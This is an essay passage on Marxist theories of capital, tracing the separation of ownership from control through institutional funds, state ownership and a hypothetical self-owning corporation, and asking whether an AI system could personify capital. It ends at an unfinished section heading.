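In 1974, the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin suggested that the separation of ownership from control might be a "pseudofact", widely repeated but never established. As Mizruchi recounts in *Berle and Means revisited* (2004), Zeitlin re-examined the 1929 list and found that for nearly half of the supposedly management-controlled companies, Berle and Means had simply failed to identify anyone in control. He argued that, by their own criteria, managers clearly controlled no more than 23 per cent of the 200 companies. Cheffins and Bank, in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009), count only 21 companies that qualified directly as management-controlled because no shareholder had 20 per cent of the votes. The others classed as management-controlled were doubtful cases, or companies whose main shareholder was another company that managers controlled.

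Researchers can miss a controlling family because it can spread its shares among relatives, trusts and holding companies. But later researchers also disagreed because they used different thresholds for control. The economist Robert Larner required a stake of 10 per cent and found no shareholder in control at 169 of the 200 largest companies in 1963. Philip Burch, a political scientist, accepted 5 per cent if the family also had someone on the board. He judged that families probably controlled 43 per cent of 300 large industrial companies in 1965, and possibly another 16 per cent. Zeitlin relied on Burch's work when he suggested that 60 per cent or more of the largest firms might have been under owner control. Burch would thus class a family with 7 per cent of the shares and a seat on the board as probably in control, while Larner would not. Cheffins and Bank suspect that most of the studies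 that found widespread owner control would have pointed to control by managers if they had used Larner's 10 per cent threshold.

Outside the United States, families kept more control of large companies. In a 1999 study of large companies in 27 wealthy economies, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer found that a family or the state typically had control, except where the law protected small shareholders very well. Mizruchi cites their study as evidence that the United States is nearly alone in having such dispersed shareholders, and he names France, Germany, Japan and South Korea as countries where ownership is still concentrated. The finance scholar Clifford Holderness disputes that the United States is an exception. He found that most public companies there also have a large shareholder, and that ownership is about as concentrated as elsewhere. Cheffins and Bank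 think he overstates how common large shareholders are. They accept that the separation of ownership and control was never complete, but still regard Berle and Means as the right place to start.

So owners gave up control much less often than Burnham supposed. But this dispute is about how many companies have no controlling owner, and it doesn't cast doubt on the better-documented cases. For example, congressional investigators traced the ultimate owners of the large blocks of Pennsylvania Railroad shares held in the names of brokers and nominees, which rules out a family secretly running the company.

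For Marx's thesis, how companies behave under each kind of control matters more than how many there are of each kind. If owners are functionaries, a firm should behave in much the same way after a salaried manager replaces them. Some sociologists of the 1950s expected the opposite. Ralf Dahrendorf thought the profit motive had never been further from the minds of the people in charge, and he called the new system "post-capitalist". Yet Larner found that owner-controlled firms earned only slightly higher profits than management-controlled ones. David James and Michael Soref studied the dismissal of chief executives at the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965. A fall in profits the year before was the strongest predictor of dismissal, and whether owners or managers controlled the firm made no significant difference. Mizruchi warns that profits are an uncertain guide to motives, since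 firms of different types may face different obstacles. This objection applies less to the dismissals, which show directly what happened to managers whose profits fell.

### Funds that own for other people

American mutual funds, pension funds and insurance companies together held 18 per cent of the country's corporate shares in 1970 and 47 per cent in 2008, according to figures that Cheffins and Bank collected. The people who decide how a fund votes its shares are mostly employees, and the money belongs to its customers or members. Monitoring, which passed from owners to directors in Marx's day, has therefore passed in part to fund employees, who monitor the directors on behalf of those customers or members.

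Critics first feared that banks would use this power. American banks managed shares for their customers through trust departments, and a 1968 congressional inquiry found that at nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of 49 major banks held at least 5 per cent of the stock this way. The economist David Kotz later concluded that banks controlled 52 of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies. But the trust departments rarely tried to run the companies whose shares they held. When a company disappointed them, they generally sold its shares, a practice known as the Wall Street rule. A bank could also expect its customers to sue if it used their shares to win business for itself.

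Index funds cannot follow the Wall Street rule. An index fund holds every company in a published list, usually in proportion to the company's market value, so its staff can't drop a company merely because they think badly of it. According to the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, the three largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together held an average of 5.2 per cent of each company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1998 and 20.5 per cent in 2017. A single family with that much would have passed Means's test for control. But the three firms compete, and each has little reason to spend money supervising a company, because rival funds that hold the same shares would gain just as much from any improvement.

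A saver who invests through an index fund chooses only the fund, and a formula determines which shares it buys. The fund usually buys them from other investors, so the company that issued them receives no new money. The company's managers choose between new looms and a second mill, and they can pay for either out of retained profits.

### Where the residual goes

Suppose the mill now belongs to a company that has £1,000,000 left after all its costs and pays it out in dividends. An index fund with 5 per cent of the shares receives £50,000. A pension fund that owns a tenth of the index fund is entitled to £5,000 of that, which helps to pay the pensions of retired schoolteachers. A retired teacher therefore receives some of the mill's surplus value, although she has probably never heard of the mill and does not direct it, choose its machines or monitor its managers. She does not hold title to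 the mill or the shares either, since the company has title to the mill and the index fund or its custodian has title to the shares.

She may not even be the residual claimant. If her pension depends on what the fund earns, she gains when the mill does well and loses when it fails. If the pension is a fixed share of her former salary, her old employer has to make up any shortfall, and may be able to pay in less when the fund does well. The employer then bears most of the risk, and because it is a public school, taxpayers ultimately bear that risk.

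Shares can also belong to a charity. Means lists the General Education Board, a foundation that John D. Rockefeller had set up to support schools, among the Pennsylvania Railroad's twenty largest shareholders in 1929. No one owned the foundation or could keep its income for themselves. The pupils it supported had no claim that they could sell or enforce, but they were still human beneficiaries. The example leaves open whether a firm could do without human owners or beneficiaries altogether.

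In the largest companies, employees direct production and choose most investments, directors and fund managers do most of the monitoring, and corporations hold the title. The capital still comes largely from people's savings, and losses fall on those people or on others who have promised to cover them. Companies and funds receive the residual first and may keep it for years, but they hold it for someone else, and only people consume it. For Marx, however, consumption was not one of capital's functions, and money the retired teacher spends on groceries cannot be reinvested in the mill.

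## Three senses in which owners might be dispensable

With employees running the mill and a fund holding its shares, it is tempting to conclude that capital no longer needs owners. That conclusion can mean three different things:

1. Another person can take the place of any particular capitalist.
2. Something other than a human being can take the owner's position.
3. The owner's position can disappear while capital remains.

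A mill may keep running under one owner after another. This leaves open whether a non-human could take the owner's place, and whether the mill could employ spinners for profit with nothing in the owner's position.

The three claims need different evidence. Firms that changed hands and went on hiring, selling and reinvesting much as before are enough to show that particular capitalists are replaceable. There are many such firms, including the English factories that creditors took over after a crisis, often keeping the ruined manufacturer on as manager.

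Such cases cannot show that a non-human could fill the owner's role, because every successor was human. Each had a body, personal wants and the legal capacity to own things and sign contracts, and we cannot tell from these cases which of these the role requires. Better evidence would be a firm that kept hiring and reinvesting while only a non-human entity controlled its capital and claimed its gains. A machine that did the manager's work would not be enough, since a person might still own the firm and collect the profit.

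The owner's position could disappear while capital remained only if workers went on earning wages and producing surplus value, and the surplus went back into production, without anyone or anything hiring the workers, owning what they made or deciding how to use the surplus. An AI system that owned a mill would fill the owner's position, so anyone who expects AI systems to become owners has to assume that the position will still exist.

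### Marx on capital without the capitalist

In the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks in which he drafted his economic theory in 1857 and 1858, Marx discusses the idea of keeping capital but dropping the capitalist. The passage is in the Chapter on Capital, in Notebook III, which he wrote between 29 November and about the middle of December 1857.

Just before this passage, Marx looks at production purely as a physical process. Spinners turn cotton into yarn, weavers turn yarn into cloth, and the capitalist plays no part. He thinks this is how economists present capital as necessary to every kind of production. They point to the cotton and the spindles, which any spinner needs, and forget that an owner is using them to make money from the spinner's work.

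Marx adds that some socialists say "we need capital, but not the capitalist". They too treat capital as a thing, when it is a relation between people. He grants that capital can pass from one capitalist to another, and that a man who loses his capital is no longer a capitalist. But he concludes that capital is "separable from an individual capitalist, but not from the capitalist", by which he means whoever employs the workers. A mill can lose any particular owner, but as long as spinners work there for wages, someone or something will hire them and keep the yarn.

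He reasons the same way about workers. A spinner who inherits or steals money may stop being a worker, but capital still needs workers. Earlier in the *Grundrisse*, discussing people who simply buy and sell, he says the owner of money is, in that role, "just as immortal as money", because his heirs take his place.

A socialist could reply that by "capital" he meant only the looms, and that a society can keep looms without keeping employers. Marx would agree. He objects to people who also want to keep wage labour, and a few pages later he calls the demand to continue wage labour while suspending capital "self-contradictory, self-dissolving". He thought that even the workers in the co-operative factories he admired had become their own capitalist.

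So the passage supports the claim that individual capitalists are replaceable, but in it Marx denies that the position of capitalist can disappear while capital remains. It does not settle whether the capitalist has to be human. Marx plainly had human owners in mind, but all he requires here is that the capitalist be capital in its "being-for-itself", Hegel's term for something that exists in its own right and holds itself apart from other things. In his account, labour-power exists only as a capacity of the worker's body, so a worker without a body would have nothing to sell. He sets no such condition for the capitalist. In *Capital*, however, he does give the capitalist consciousness and a will, and whether a non-human owner could supply these, or manage without them, needs a separate argument.

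His denial that the position can disappear is partly a matter of definition. If whatever hires the spinners and keeps the yarn counts as the capitalist, then every mill with wage workers must have one. But that definition also lets a state or a company count as the capitalist, which makes it harder to insist that a capitalist must be a human being.

### When the state owns the mill

Suppose the government nationalises the mill. The spinners still work for wages, and the £10 of surplus value now goes to the treasury. A salaried director runs the mill, and nobody owns a share in it.

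For Engels, this mill would only have changed capitalists. He called the modern state "the ideal personification of the total national capital" and thought it became more of an actual capitalist with every industry it took over. In a footnote, he mocked people who mistook all state ownership for socialism. By their reasoning, he wrote, the royal porcelain works and even the regimental tailor would be socialist institutions.

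Amadeo Bordiga, the first leader of the Italian Communist Party, draws a more radical conclusion in *Doctrine of the Body Possessed by the Devil* (1951). He starts with a factory owner who provides everything himself, then takes away the owner's contributions one at a time. Like Marx's manufacturer with his loan and hired manager, the owner can borrow the money from a bank and have engineers and accountants run the factory. He can also rent the building and the looms. His only remaining contribution is noticing that some product will sell for more than it costs to make.

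Bordiga thinks that even this job needs nobody in particular, since people pass in and out of the ruling class faster and faster. In his view, an economy is capitalist because each enterprise has a protected right to its products and the proceeds from selling them. He calls a state that runs factories and sells their output for money "a firm among firms". He also does not think that capital depends on private ownership. Bordiga (1958) points out that capital itself took scattered tools from small producers and gathered them in large masses. He concludes in the earlier essay that capital continues without the capitalist, and that "the human subject has become useless".

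His example doesn't support this. INA, the Italian state insurance institute, had large sums to invest. Promoters with luxurious offices and no money would register a company whose only asset was a plan, such as raising cockerels on old army bases, and INA would pay for it. The promoters made a profit if the birds sold. If nobody wanted them, the promoters had already collected their payments, and the loss fell on the workers whose contributions had funded INA. Bordiga calls such a promoter a capitalist without capital. But the promoters made the plans and took the gains, so people still occupied the owner's position, even if they put up none of the money and didn't stay long. The story is good evidence that individual capitalists come and go and can push their losses on to others, but it doesn't show that capital can do without people.

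The Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories, is a harder case. An obvious objection to Bordiga is that Soviet officials had taken the owner's position, since they fixed wages and decided how much of the surplus to invest. Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher who wrote under the name Chaulieu, regarded the officials as a new ruling class. Bordiga disagreed, arguing that every class society has had a bureaucracy and that the Soviet one was an apparatus of capitalist rule, not a class of its own. A Soviet official could not sell his post or leave it to his children, which supports Bordiga's view.

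But neither answer leaves the owner's position empty. In Castoriadis's view a group of people held it jointly, while in Bordiga's the state held it and officials acted for the state as managers act for a company. Bordiga's answer lends some support to the idea that the occupant need not be human, though people still had to do everything on the state's behalf.

Marxists also never agreed that the Soviet Union was capitalist. Goldner, in *Communism is the Material Human Community*, lists "degenerated workers' state" and "bureaucratic collectivism" among the rival descriptions. If either is correct, the country had no capital in Marx's sense, so it can't be an example of capital without capitalists.

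Bordiga's French follower Jacques Camatte took the idea further in *Capital and Community*, which builds on the *Grundrisse* and on the draft chapter where Marx equates the capitalist's functions with those of capital. Camatte argued that capital had escaped everyone's control and become a community, and that capitalists were as subject to it as anyone else. This comes closest to the claim that the owner's position has disappeared while capital remains. Bonefeld (1995), in *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, criticised other Marxists for similarly treating capital as a subject, which he said leads them to ask how capital produces instead of how people produce capital. The criticism also applies to Camatte. Somebody in every factory still hires workers and sets their pay, and a theory that leaves those people out hasn't shown that capital can do without them.

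### The company that buys itself

State ownership replaces many owners with a single large one. A company that buys all its own shares seems to have no owner left. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a company in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), and *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells his story. An entrepreneur called Rupert Personless and several partners set up the Personless Corporation to make widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. Shareholders multiply, the founders retire, and professional managers take control. Then the company buys back all its shares. Finally, it dismisses its whole staff and hands all management powers to computers.

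Dan-Cohen removes the managers and the workers together. The table treats them separately because it matters greatly to Marx whether there are wage workers.

| Stage | Who can claim the profit | Who makes the decisions | Who makes the widgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | Rupert and his partners | Rupert and his partners | Wage workers |
| Public company | Many shareholders | Professional managers | Wage workers |
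| After the buy-back | Only the company | Professional managers | Wage workers |
| Computers replace the managers | Only the company | Computers | Wage workers |
| Machines replace the workers | Only the company | Computers | Machines |

Until the buy-back, only other humans replace the human owners. The buy-back itself is harder to describe. In *Persons, Things and Corporations*, the economist Katsuhito Iwai (1999) points out that shareholders own the company and the company owns the factory, so a shareholder who takes a gadget from the factory is stealing. The company is therefore both an owner and a piece of property. Dan-Cohen calls a company that has bought all its own shares "ownerless", but Iwai replies that it owns itself. He thinks it is the most "personified" corporation the law could allow, because nobody else can treat it as property.

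The better description depends on what happens to the shares. Under the model statute that many American states follow, shares that a company buys back count as unissued. If Personless had 1,000 shares and bought them all, no one, including Personless, would have any shares to hold or vote, so "ownerless" would be the more accurate word. Iwai's description fits a company that can keep its own shares and vote with them, and he acknowledges that the law generally doesn't allow this.

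The widget makers would hardly notice the difference. Personless still employs them, owns the widgets and keeps the proceeds. No one can demand a dividend from it, and if it held its own shares, a dividend on them would only move money between its own accounts. The shareholders are gone, and the company itself now holds the owner's position.

Personless also has to pay for the shares. If it is worth £1,000,000 and has no debts, the shareholders will want roughly £1,000,000 for them. Even if it can borrow the whole sum, it will then owe about as much as it owns, and some countries forbid buy-backs that reduce a company's capital. Until it has repaid the loan out of its profits, other people will still have a large claim on the company, as creditors instead of shareholders. They stand to lose money if it fails, and they may be able to seize its factories.

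Iwai gets around the ban on a company voting its own shares by having companies own one another. If companies A and B each hold a majority of the other's shares, no outsider can outvote them. Where the law limits such holdings to 5 per cent, twelve companies can each buy 5 per cent of every other company in the group. The other eleven then hold 11 × 5 = 55 per cent of each company's shares. With a limit of 1 per cent, the group would need fifty-two companies.

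This takes control away from human shareholders but leaves them a claim to the profits. Outsiders still own 45 per cent of each of the twelve companies. When one company pays out £100, outsiders get £45 and the other eleven companies get £55. If those eleven then pay out the £55, outsiders get another £24.75, and so on until the whole £100 has left the group. The companies can keep the money from outsiders only by not paying it out.

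Large Japanese companies came fairly close to this arrangement. In 1989, the core companies of the Sumitomo group held an average of 27.5 per cent of one another's shares, well short of a majority, but companies also had other friendly shareholders. In a survey that Iwai reports, 84 per cent of the public companies that replied believed that shareholders they could rely on held more than half their stock. Japan had only three reported takeover bids between 1971 and 1990.

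The managers of these companies did not see enriching shareholders as their main task. In a 1988 survey, 63 per cent of American companies and 2.7 per cent of Japanese ones put shareholders' capital gains among their three most important goals. The most common Japanese answer was increasing the share of new products and operations. The survey covered 724 Japanese companies and only 73 American ones, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. *What is a Business Corporation* (Iwai, 2025) cites a 1991 survey in which German and French managers also denied that a company belongs solely to its shareholders. Accumulation evidently does not require human shareholders to be in control.

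It still required human managers. Iwai insists that a company has no will of its own and can act only through people. On his account, the aim of survival and growth comes from managers and long-serving employees, whose skills are often of little use elsewhere. Watson (2021) dates the separation of the company from human beings much earlier, to the seventeenth century, when the English East India Company's board had to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. The board's role sounds much like that of Marx's functionary, but people still sat on the board and received the dividends.

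Personless becomes a real test of whether a non-human owner is possible only when computers replace the managers. If the remaining widget makers then asked for a rise, no human would have the authority to grant or refuse it, and no shareholder would gain from a refusal. If such a company kept hiring and reinvesting for many years, that would be strong evidence that the owner need not be human.

Dan-Cohen's point, by contrast, was about law. Personless could enforce its contracts and had to honour them whether people or computers ran it, and he suggested that "intelligent machine" was a better metaphor for a large organisation than "person". Another legal scholar, Elizabeth Pollman, objected in 2011 that a corporation without human involvement seemed implausible. Reyes answers that machine learning and blockchains (shared digital ledgers that can carry out transactions automatically) now make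 something close to such a corporation possible.

So far, most of the practical steps have concerned management. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists AI systems that companies have named as directors or executives, starting in 2014 with a program called VITAL at a Hong Kong venture capital firm. A seat on the board does not make a program an owner. Foundation-owned firms can operate with no individual entitled to the profits, but people run the foundations. A bill that President Javier Milei introduced in Argentina would go further and create companies in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required" (Milei, quoted by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins).

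The last stage of Dan-Cohen's story, in which the workers go too, no longer tests Marx's claim about the capitalist who confronts the worker. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx describes a capitalist who arrives in a colony and finds that his capital "ceases to be capital without wage labour". Settlers who can get their own land don't need to work for him, so the economist Edward Gibbon Wakefield proposed making land artificially expensive. By Marx's test, the machines of a fully automated Personless are not capital in their own factory, however profitable the company is. On Marx's account, it could still earn a profit in an economy where other firms employ people, because competition spreads surplus value among firms, including those that produce little of it themselves. But if every firm dismissed its workers, wage labour would disappear, along with capital and the capitalist's position.

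## The argument that an AI system could personify capital

After computers replace its managers, the Personless Corporation still has widget makers on wages and a profit to reinvest. The case for calling those computers the personification of its capital has three premises:

1. A capitalist is whoever performs a certain function, which is to advance money in order to get more back and then to advance the gain as well.
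2. Nothing in this function requires a human body or human needs.
3. An AI system can perform it.

If all three claims are true, an AI system could personify capital. The writers who come closest to this conclusion each defend only part of the argument, and some of them were writing about workers or capital as a whole rather than owners.

### The loop and the pocket

The first premise is close to what Marx says in *Capital*, provided it is about the capitalist's role and not the whole person. The political economist Ian Wright describes this role more exactly in a 2020 essay on capital as a "real god", where he treats each large private fortune as a control loop, like a thermostat. The loop's goal is the highest average return on every pound, and its inputs are the rates of profit on the fortune's holdings. The capitalist, or an expert he employs, compares these rates and moves money from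 the worst holdings to the best.

Suppose an owner has £600 in a cotton mill that earns 4 per cent and £400 in a shipyard that earns 9 per cent. He makes £24 + £36 = £60 a year, or 6 per cent. If he moves £300 from the mill to the shipyard and the rates hold, he makes £12 + £63 = £75, or 7.5 per cent. A fortune whose owner neglects to move money to where it earns more shrinks relative to others. Wright concludes that owners and workers are both replaceable parts of the loop, because a fortune can long outlast any of them.

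A loop of this kind can seem to have a will. *Rishi's one real god* (Demarty, 2022) applies Wright's idea to the fall of the British prime minister Liz Truss, whom "the markets" had supposedly stopped trusting. Truss's government announced a plan to borrow and spend, and the Bank of England made clear that interest rates would rise. This upset financial contracts held by pension funds, which then had to put up more collateral. They all sold government bonds at once to raise it, and bond prices crashed. Demarty concludes that Wright's real god is still "not really a god". A bank, a fund or a minister took each step for ordinary reasons.

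But a salaried analyst can carry out every step of Wright's loop without being a capitalist. In Marx's account, the money must also return to the capitalist's pocket, and here it returns to the employer's. The function therefore has two parts, running the circuit and claiming the gains. If an AI system moves a billionaire's money between mills and shipyards, it does the first part, but the billionaire is still the capitalist. For the argument to work, the first premise must include the claim to the gains, which makes the third premise harder to establish.

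### Bodies and needs

The media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen has done most to defend the second premise. He argues that the personifications of economic categories need not be human, in a draft called "Perfect Machines", a 2018 article for the theatre and media journal *Maske und Kothurn*, and the book *Inhuman Power* (2019), co-written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff. In Marx's day only humans could hire, sell or work for wages, so Marx had no reason to ask whether these roles required a human.

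*Inhuman Power* discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to act in almost any domain. According to Khreiche's (2020) *Book Review*, the book uses research on animals and the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol to challenge Marx's assumptions about what only humans can do. The book suggests that if artificial general intelligence arrived, humanity might turn out to be "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

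Kjøsen is mainly concerned with AI workers, who must meet different conditions from owners. A worker in Marx's sense has only his labour-power to sell and must add value by his work. Whether a machine's work can add value is the most disputed point in the subject. An owner needs money to advance, the purpose of increasing it, and other people who will accept him as the owner of what he buys and sells. He doesn't have to add value or need a wage, and human needs even get in his way because they compete with accumulation. So the second premise is easier to defend for an AI owner than for an AI worker. But recognition is harder for an AI owner to get, because a worker asks others only for a wage, while an owner asks them to respect his property.

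An AI system is also a peculiar candidate because it is normally something a firm has bought. Marx brought persons into *Capital* because commodities cannot take themselves to market. According to *Inhuman Power*, capitalism has a drive to "animate commodities" so that they increasingly find their own way to buyers. An AI system that sold its own services and hired its own staff would be the extreme case. Capital would still have a personification, because the staff would still face something that paid their wages and kept what they made. The AI system would have taken on that role, and if it also kept the proceeds, it would no longer be anyone's commodity.

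The second premise overlooks one way in which human needs matter. The reluctant mill owner bought new machines only because he feared ruin. An AI owner with no family to feed might be indifferent to ruin. Competition could still drive its firm out of business, but the threat would not influence the AI's decisions unless it had some other reason to stay in business. The owner's function therefore requires something that makes losses matter to the owner, though it need not be a human need.

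The British philosopher Nick Land regards the human features of capitalism as a stage that capital passes through. He is the best-known right-wing exponent of accelerationism, the view that the way past the present order is to speed up capitalism's technological change. In a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Land said that the identity in his title, meaning that the two have the same end, had been his only real question for twenty years. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any outside revolution could. *Inhuman Power*, in a passage quoted by Sam Popowich in the journal New Proposals (2021), describes the outcome Land expects as "capital's emancipation from the human".

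This claim is much stronger than the argument needs. Someone could accept that an AI system could personify capital and still think it will never happen, because human owners don't want to give up their property. Land's evidence is the trend of machines taking over one human task after another. But owners ordered those machines and took the profits, so the trend gives little reason to expect that machines will replace the owners next. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a critical article on Land's concept of capital, grants that he follows real and important tendencies. It argues that contradictions in his philosophy make capital's break with human subjectivity doubtful, and it counters his vision of a technological singularity with the climate crisis.

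### What AI systems can do for capital

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most detailed support for the third premise. They describe capital in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent observes its surroundings and acts, and its reward is the capital it gains. One way to write its goal is as a sum over time:

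r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the gain in the current year, r₁ the gain in the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later gains. If γ is 0.9, a gain of £12 next year is worth £10.80, which is more than a gain of £10 today. If γ is 0.8, it is worth £9.60, which is less.

The sum includes only gains, so it resembles Marx's circuit M–C–M′ without the capitalist's competing desire to enjoy the money. Carissimo and Korecki also point out that no agent can be sure of reaching a maximum, because new possibilities keep appearing and old ones close for good. An agent can only keep pursuing more, as Marx's merchant does with his £110.

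In their terms, an "agent of capital" is anyone or anything that pursues such a goal, whether a person, a company, a nation or an AI system. Their main example is the program that chooses what a social media user sees next. It uses data about the user to make recommendations that keep them on the platform, which sells their attention to advertisers. They think AI systems are the best agents of capital that humans have yet created. In a footnote they add that a fully automated system of capital that no longer depends on humanity "is not an impossibility".

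An agent of capital in this sense falls well short of a personification of capital in Marx's sense. Carissimo and Korecki associate the beginnings of capital with the farming surpluses of around 10,000 BC, long before wage labour was common, and their definition doesn't mention owners. The advertisers pay the platform, and the recommendation program has no money. It could not move from social media to shipbuilding if shipbuilding were more profitable. The program does work that increases somebody's capital, as did the looms Marx wrote about.

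An owner's work includes spotting new uses for money. Wright, in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, doubts that machines can do this. He imagines two equally profitable taxi firms, one with robot drivers and one with human drivers. When people start wanting restaurant meals at home, the human drivers notice and begin to deliver food between fares, while the robots carry on as before because their programming doesn't cover the new demand. Wright concludes that humans have universal powers and machines only particular ones. His contrast fits a program built for one task, but it is much less convincing for today's general-purpose AI systems, which can read about a change in demand and plan how to profit from it. Wright himself expected future robot taxis to notice new markets.

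An AI system might therefore perform three of the owner's seven functions: directing production, choosing investments and monitoring managers. Holding title and receiving the residual are not tasks that anyone can do well or badly. Someone has title because other people and the courts treat him as having it. For these two functions, the third premise depends on whether they would treat an AI system the same way, and improving the system's abilities cannot settle that.

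### Consciousness and will

Besides giving the capitalist a function, Marx describes him as capital "endowed with consciousness and a will", and an opponent of the argument can reply that an AI system has neither. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the phrase means. It may require that the capitalist have experiences, such as the feeling of wanting money or fearing bankruptcy, or only that he pursue an aim and choose the means to it.

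Some evidence supports the first reading. In the draft chapter *Results of the Direct Production Process*, Marx writes that the capitalist finds satisfaction in his relationship with the worker, while the worker experiences it as enslavement and rebels. The capitalist's two souls in the finished book also suggest an inner life.

The second reading fits the definition in chapter 4 better. Marx brings in consciousness there to explain how the circuit's aim becomes somebody's purpose. He uses a similar idea in chapter 7, in a passage Wright quotes, to distinguish human work from that of animals. The worst architect differs from the best bee because he has built the cell in his mind before he builds it in wax. The important difference is that the architect has a plan, and Marx says nothing about how it feels to have one. Wright answers that sophisticated robots also make plans and follow goals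 of a kind, and that for producing surplus value "all that matters is behavior". He is talking about workers, but the point also applies to owners.

Suppose the second mill owner felt nothing but otherwise did exactly what he does now. He would still notice his losses and order the new machines. The spinners would get the same wages and his rivals would face the same competition. Experience makes no difference to anything that Marx uses the capitalist to explain, so requiring it would add nothing to the theory's explanations. Experience would matter if nothing could make such choices without it. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds and would need its own evidence.

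Carissimo and Korecki give a reason to doubt that AI systems meet even the weaker requirement. They hold that an optimisation process has no intent because it cannot judge what ought to be done. People find meaning in what a language model writes, but they think this meaning only reflects the people who wrote the model's training data. They also think that humans can act on values that are hard to measure, such as an ethical principle, while AI systems can work only with quantities.

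However, the same authors say that an agent of capital pursues a goal. They must therefore think that a system can pursue a goal without intending anything, and Marx's explanation of the mill seems to require only that the goal be pursued. If they are right about values, an AI system might come closer than a human owner to having accumulation as its sole motive. But a system trained on human writing may well weigh other considerations, and its makers may have trained it to do so.

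The existence of companies does not settle which of the two readings is right. A company can own a mill without having a mind of its own, but it relies on the consciousness and will of the people who run it. An ownerless firm run by computers would have no human mind to rely on.

Another of Marx's terms, "character mask", fits an AI owner less well, because a mask has a wearer. The worker's complaint in chapter 10 depends on the contrast between wearer and mask. If an AI system had no aim except accumulation, the worker could not draw that contrast, because there would be nothing behind the role to appeal to. Such a system might personify capital without wearing a mask.

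### The profit rate without workers

A different objection would hold even if an AI system had a rich inner life. If only human labour creates value and capital depends on wage labour, as Marx thought, a fully automated economy would contain no capital for an AI system, or anyone else, to personify. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli compares theories of automation and similarly argues that the process by which capital gains value cannot be separated from living labour and social relations.

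Marx divides the capital a firm advances into constant capital (c), which pays for materials and wear on machines, and variable capital (v), which pays wages. The rate of profit is s/(c+v), where s is surplus value. The spinning mill advances £80 of constant and £20 of variable capital and gains £10 of surplus value, so its rate of profit is 10/(80+20), or 10 per cent.

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) applies this formula to AI. He says that as far as he knows nobody had asked what AI would mean from Marx's point of view, though Kjøsen had been writing about androids and surplus value since 2013. Milanovic reasons that as firms replace workers with AI, v approaches zero, and s and the rate of profit fall toward zero with it. He concludes that full automation would end capitalism, because capitalists will not invest without a profit.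 The table shows this for a mill that always advances £100 but employs fewer and fewer spinners, who still work two hours for their wages for every hour they work for the owner.

| Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit | Rate if wages fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £10 | 10% | 37.5% |
| £90 | £10 | £5 | 5% | 16.7% |
| £98 | £2 | £1 | 1% | 3.1% |
| £100 | £0 | £0 | 0% | 0% |

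Milanovic says that a very small v means a very small s, however hard the owner exploits the workers. This holds only if v falls because there is less work. If food became so cheap that the original spinners could live on £1 instead of £20, they would still add £30 of value, and the owner would keep £29 of it. His rate of profit would be 29/81, or about 36 per cent. The rate falls because there are fewer workers. Surplus value can't exceed the value they add, so the rate can't exceed that value divided by c, which is how the last column is calculated. With few enough workers, the rate would be low even if they were unpaid.

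Competition nonetheless pushes each firm to automate. Milanovic notes that Marxists such as Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman expected this long before AI. By each trying to raise their own profit, owners would together bring the general rate of profit down to zero.

Milanovic doesn't expect that to happen, because he thinks automation in one part of the economy will increase demand for human work in another. He mentions nursing, top-class cooking, sport and really good teaching, and doubts that people will ever admire an artificial ice-skater as much as a human one. Suppose the automated sector advances £900, all of it constant capital, and the human sector advances £20 in constant capital and £80 in wages. If the human workers produce £80 of surplus value, the economy makes £80 on £1,000, a profit rate of 8 per cent. Capital moves towards the more profitable sector until both earn that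 rate. The automated sector then receives £72 and the human sector £8, although the human sector's workers produced all the surplus.

An AI owner of an automated factory could thus make a good profit while employing no one. It would resemble a lender, who also lives on surplus value from workers he has never hired. So Marx's theory of value rules out AI owners only if the human sector disappears, or shrinks until hardly any surplus is left to share. A reader who replied to Milanovic thought the human sector might shrink, because children who grow up with AI-made music and writing may not acquire a taste for what humans make.

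Milanovic argues that full automation would also destroy profits on mainstream economic theory, because people without wages could not buy the products. Another reader answered him with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Leave out government and foreign trade, and suppose workers spend all their wages. Total income is then profits plus wages, and total spending is workers' consumption plus capitalists' consumption plus investment. Income equals spending, and wages equal workers' consumption, so these two cancel:

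profits = capitalists' consumption + investment

If capitalists spend £4 on themselves and £6 on machines, profits are £10, whether wages are £20 or nothing. An AI owner might consume nothing. Profits would then equal investment, and firms would sell each other machines for making more machines. Carissimo and Korecki quote a line of Land's that predicts something like this, in which "production-for-production" replaces production for profit.

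Kalecki's equation resolves the worry about missing customers but not Marx's objection, because it counts money that changes hands and doesn't measure unpaid labour. If capital is defined only as money that grows, these firms could be said to have plenty of it, but under Marx's full definition they would have none, despite their machines, money and rising sales.

In an earlier essay on the profit rate, Cosmonaut's *The Capitalist in the 21st Century* (2026), the same reader argues that as firms invest more of their profits, capitalists have less to consume and their class shrinks. The essay predicts that the state will then succeed human owners by taking more control of investment. If it is right, the decline of human capitalists would not by itself make room for AI ones.

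### AI workers

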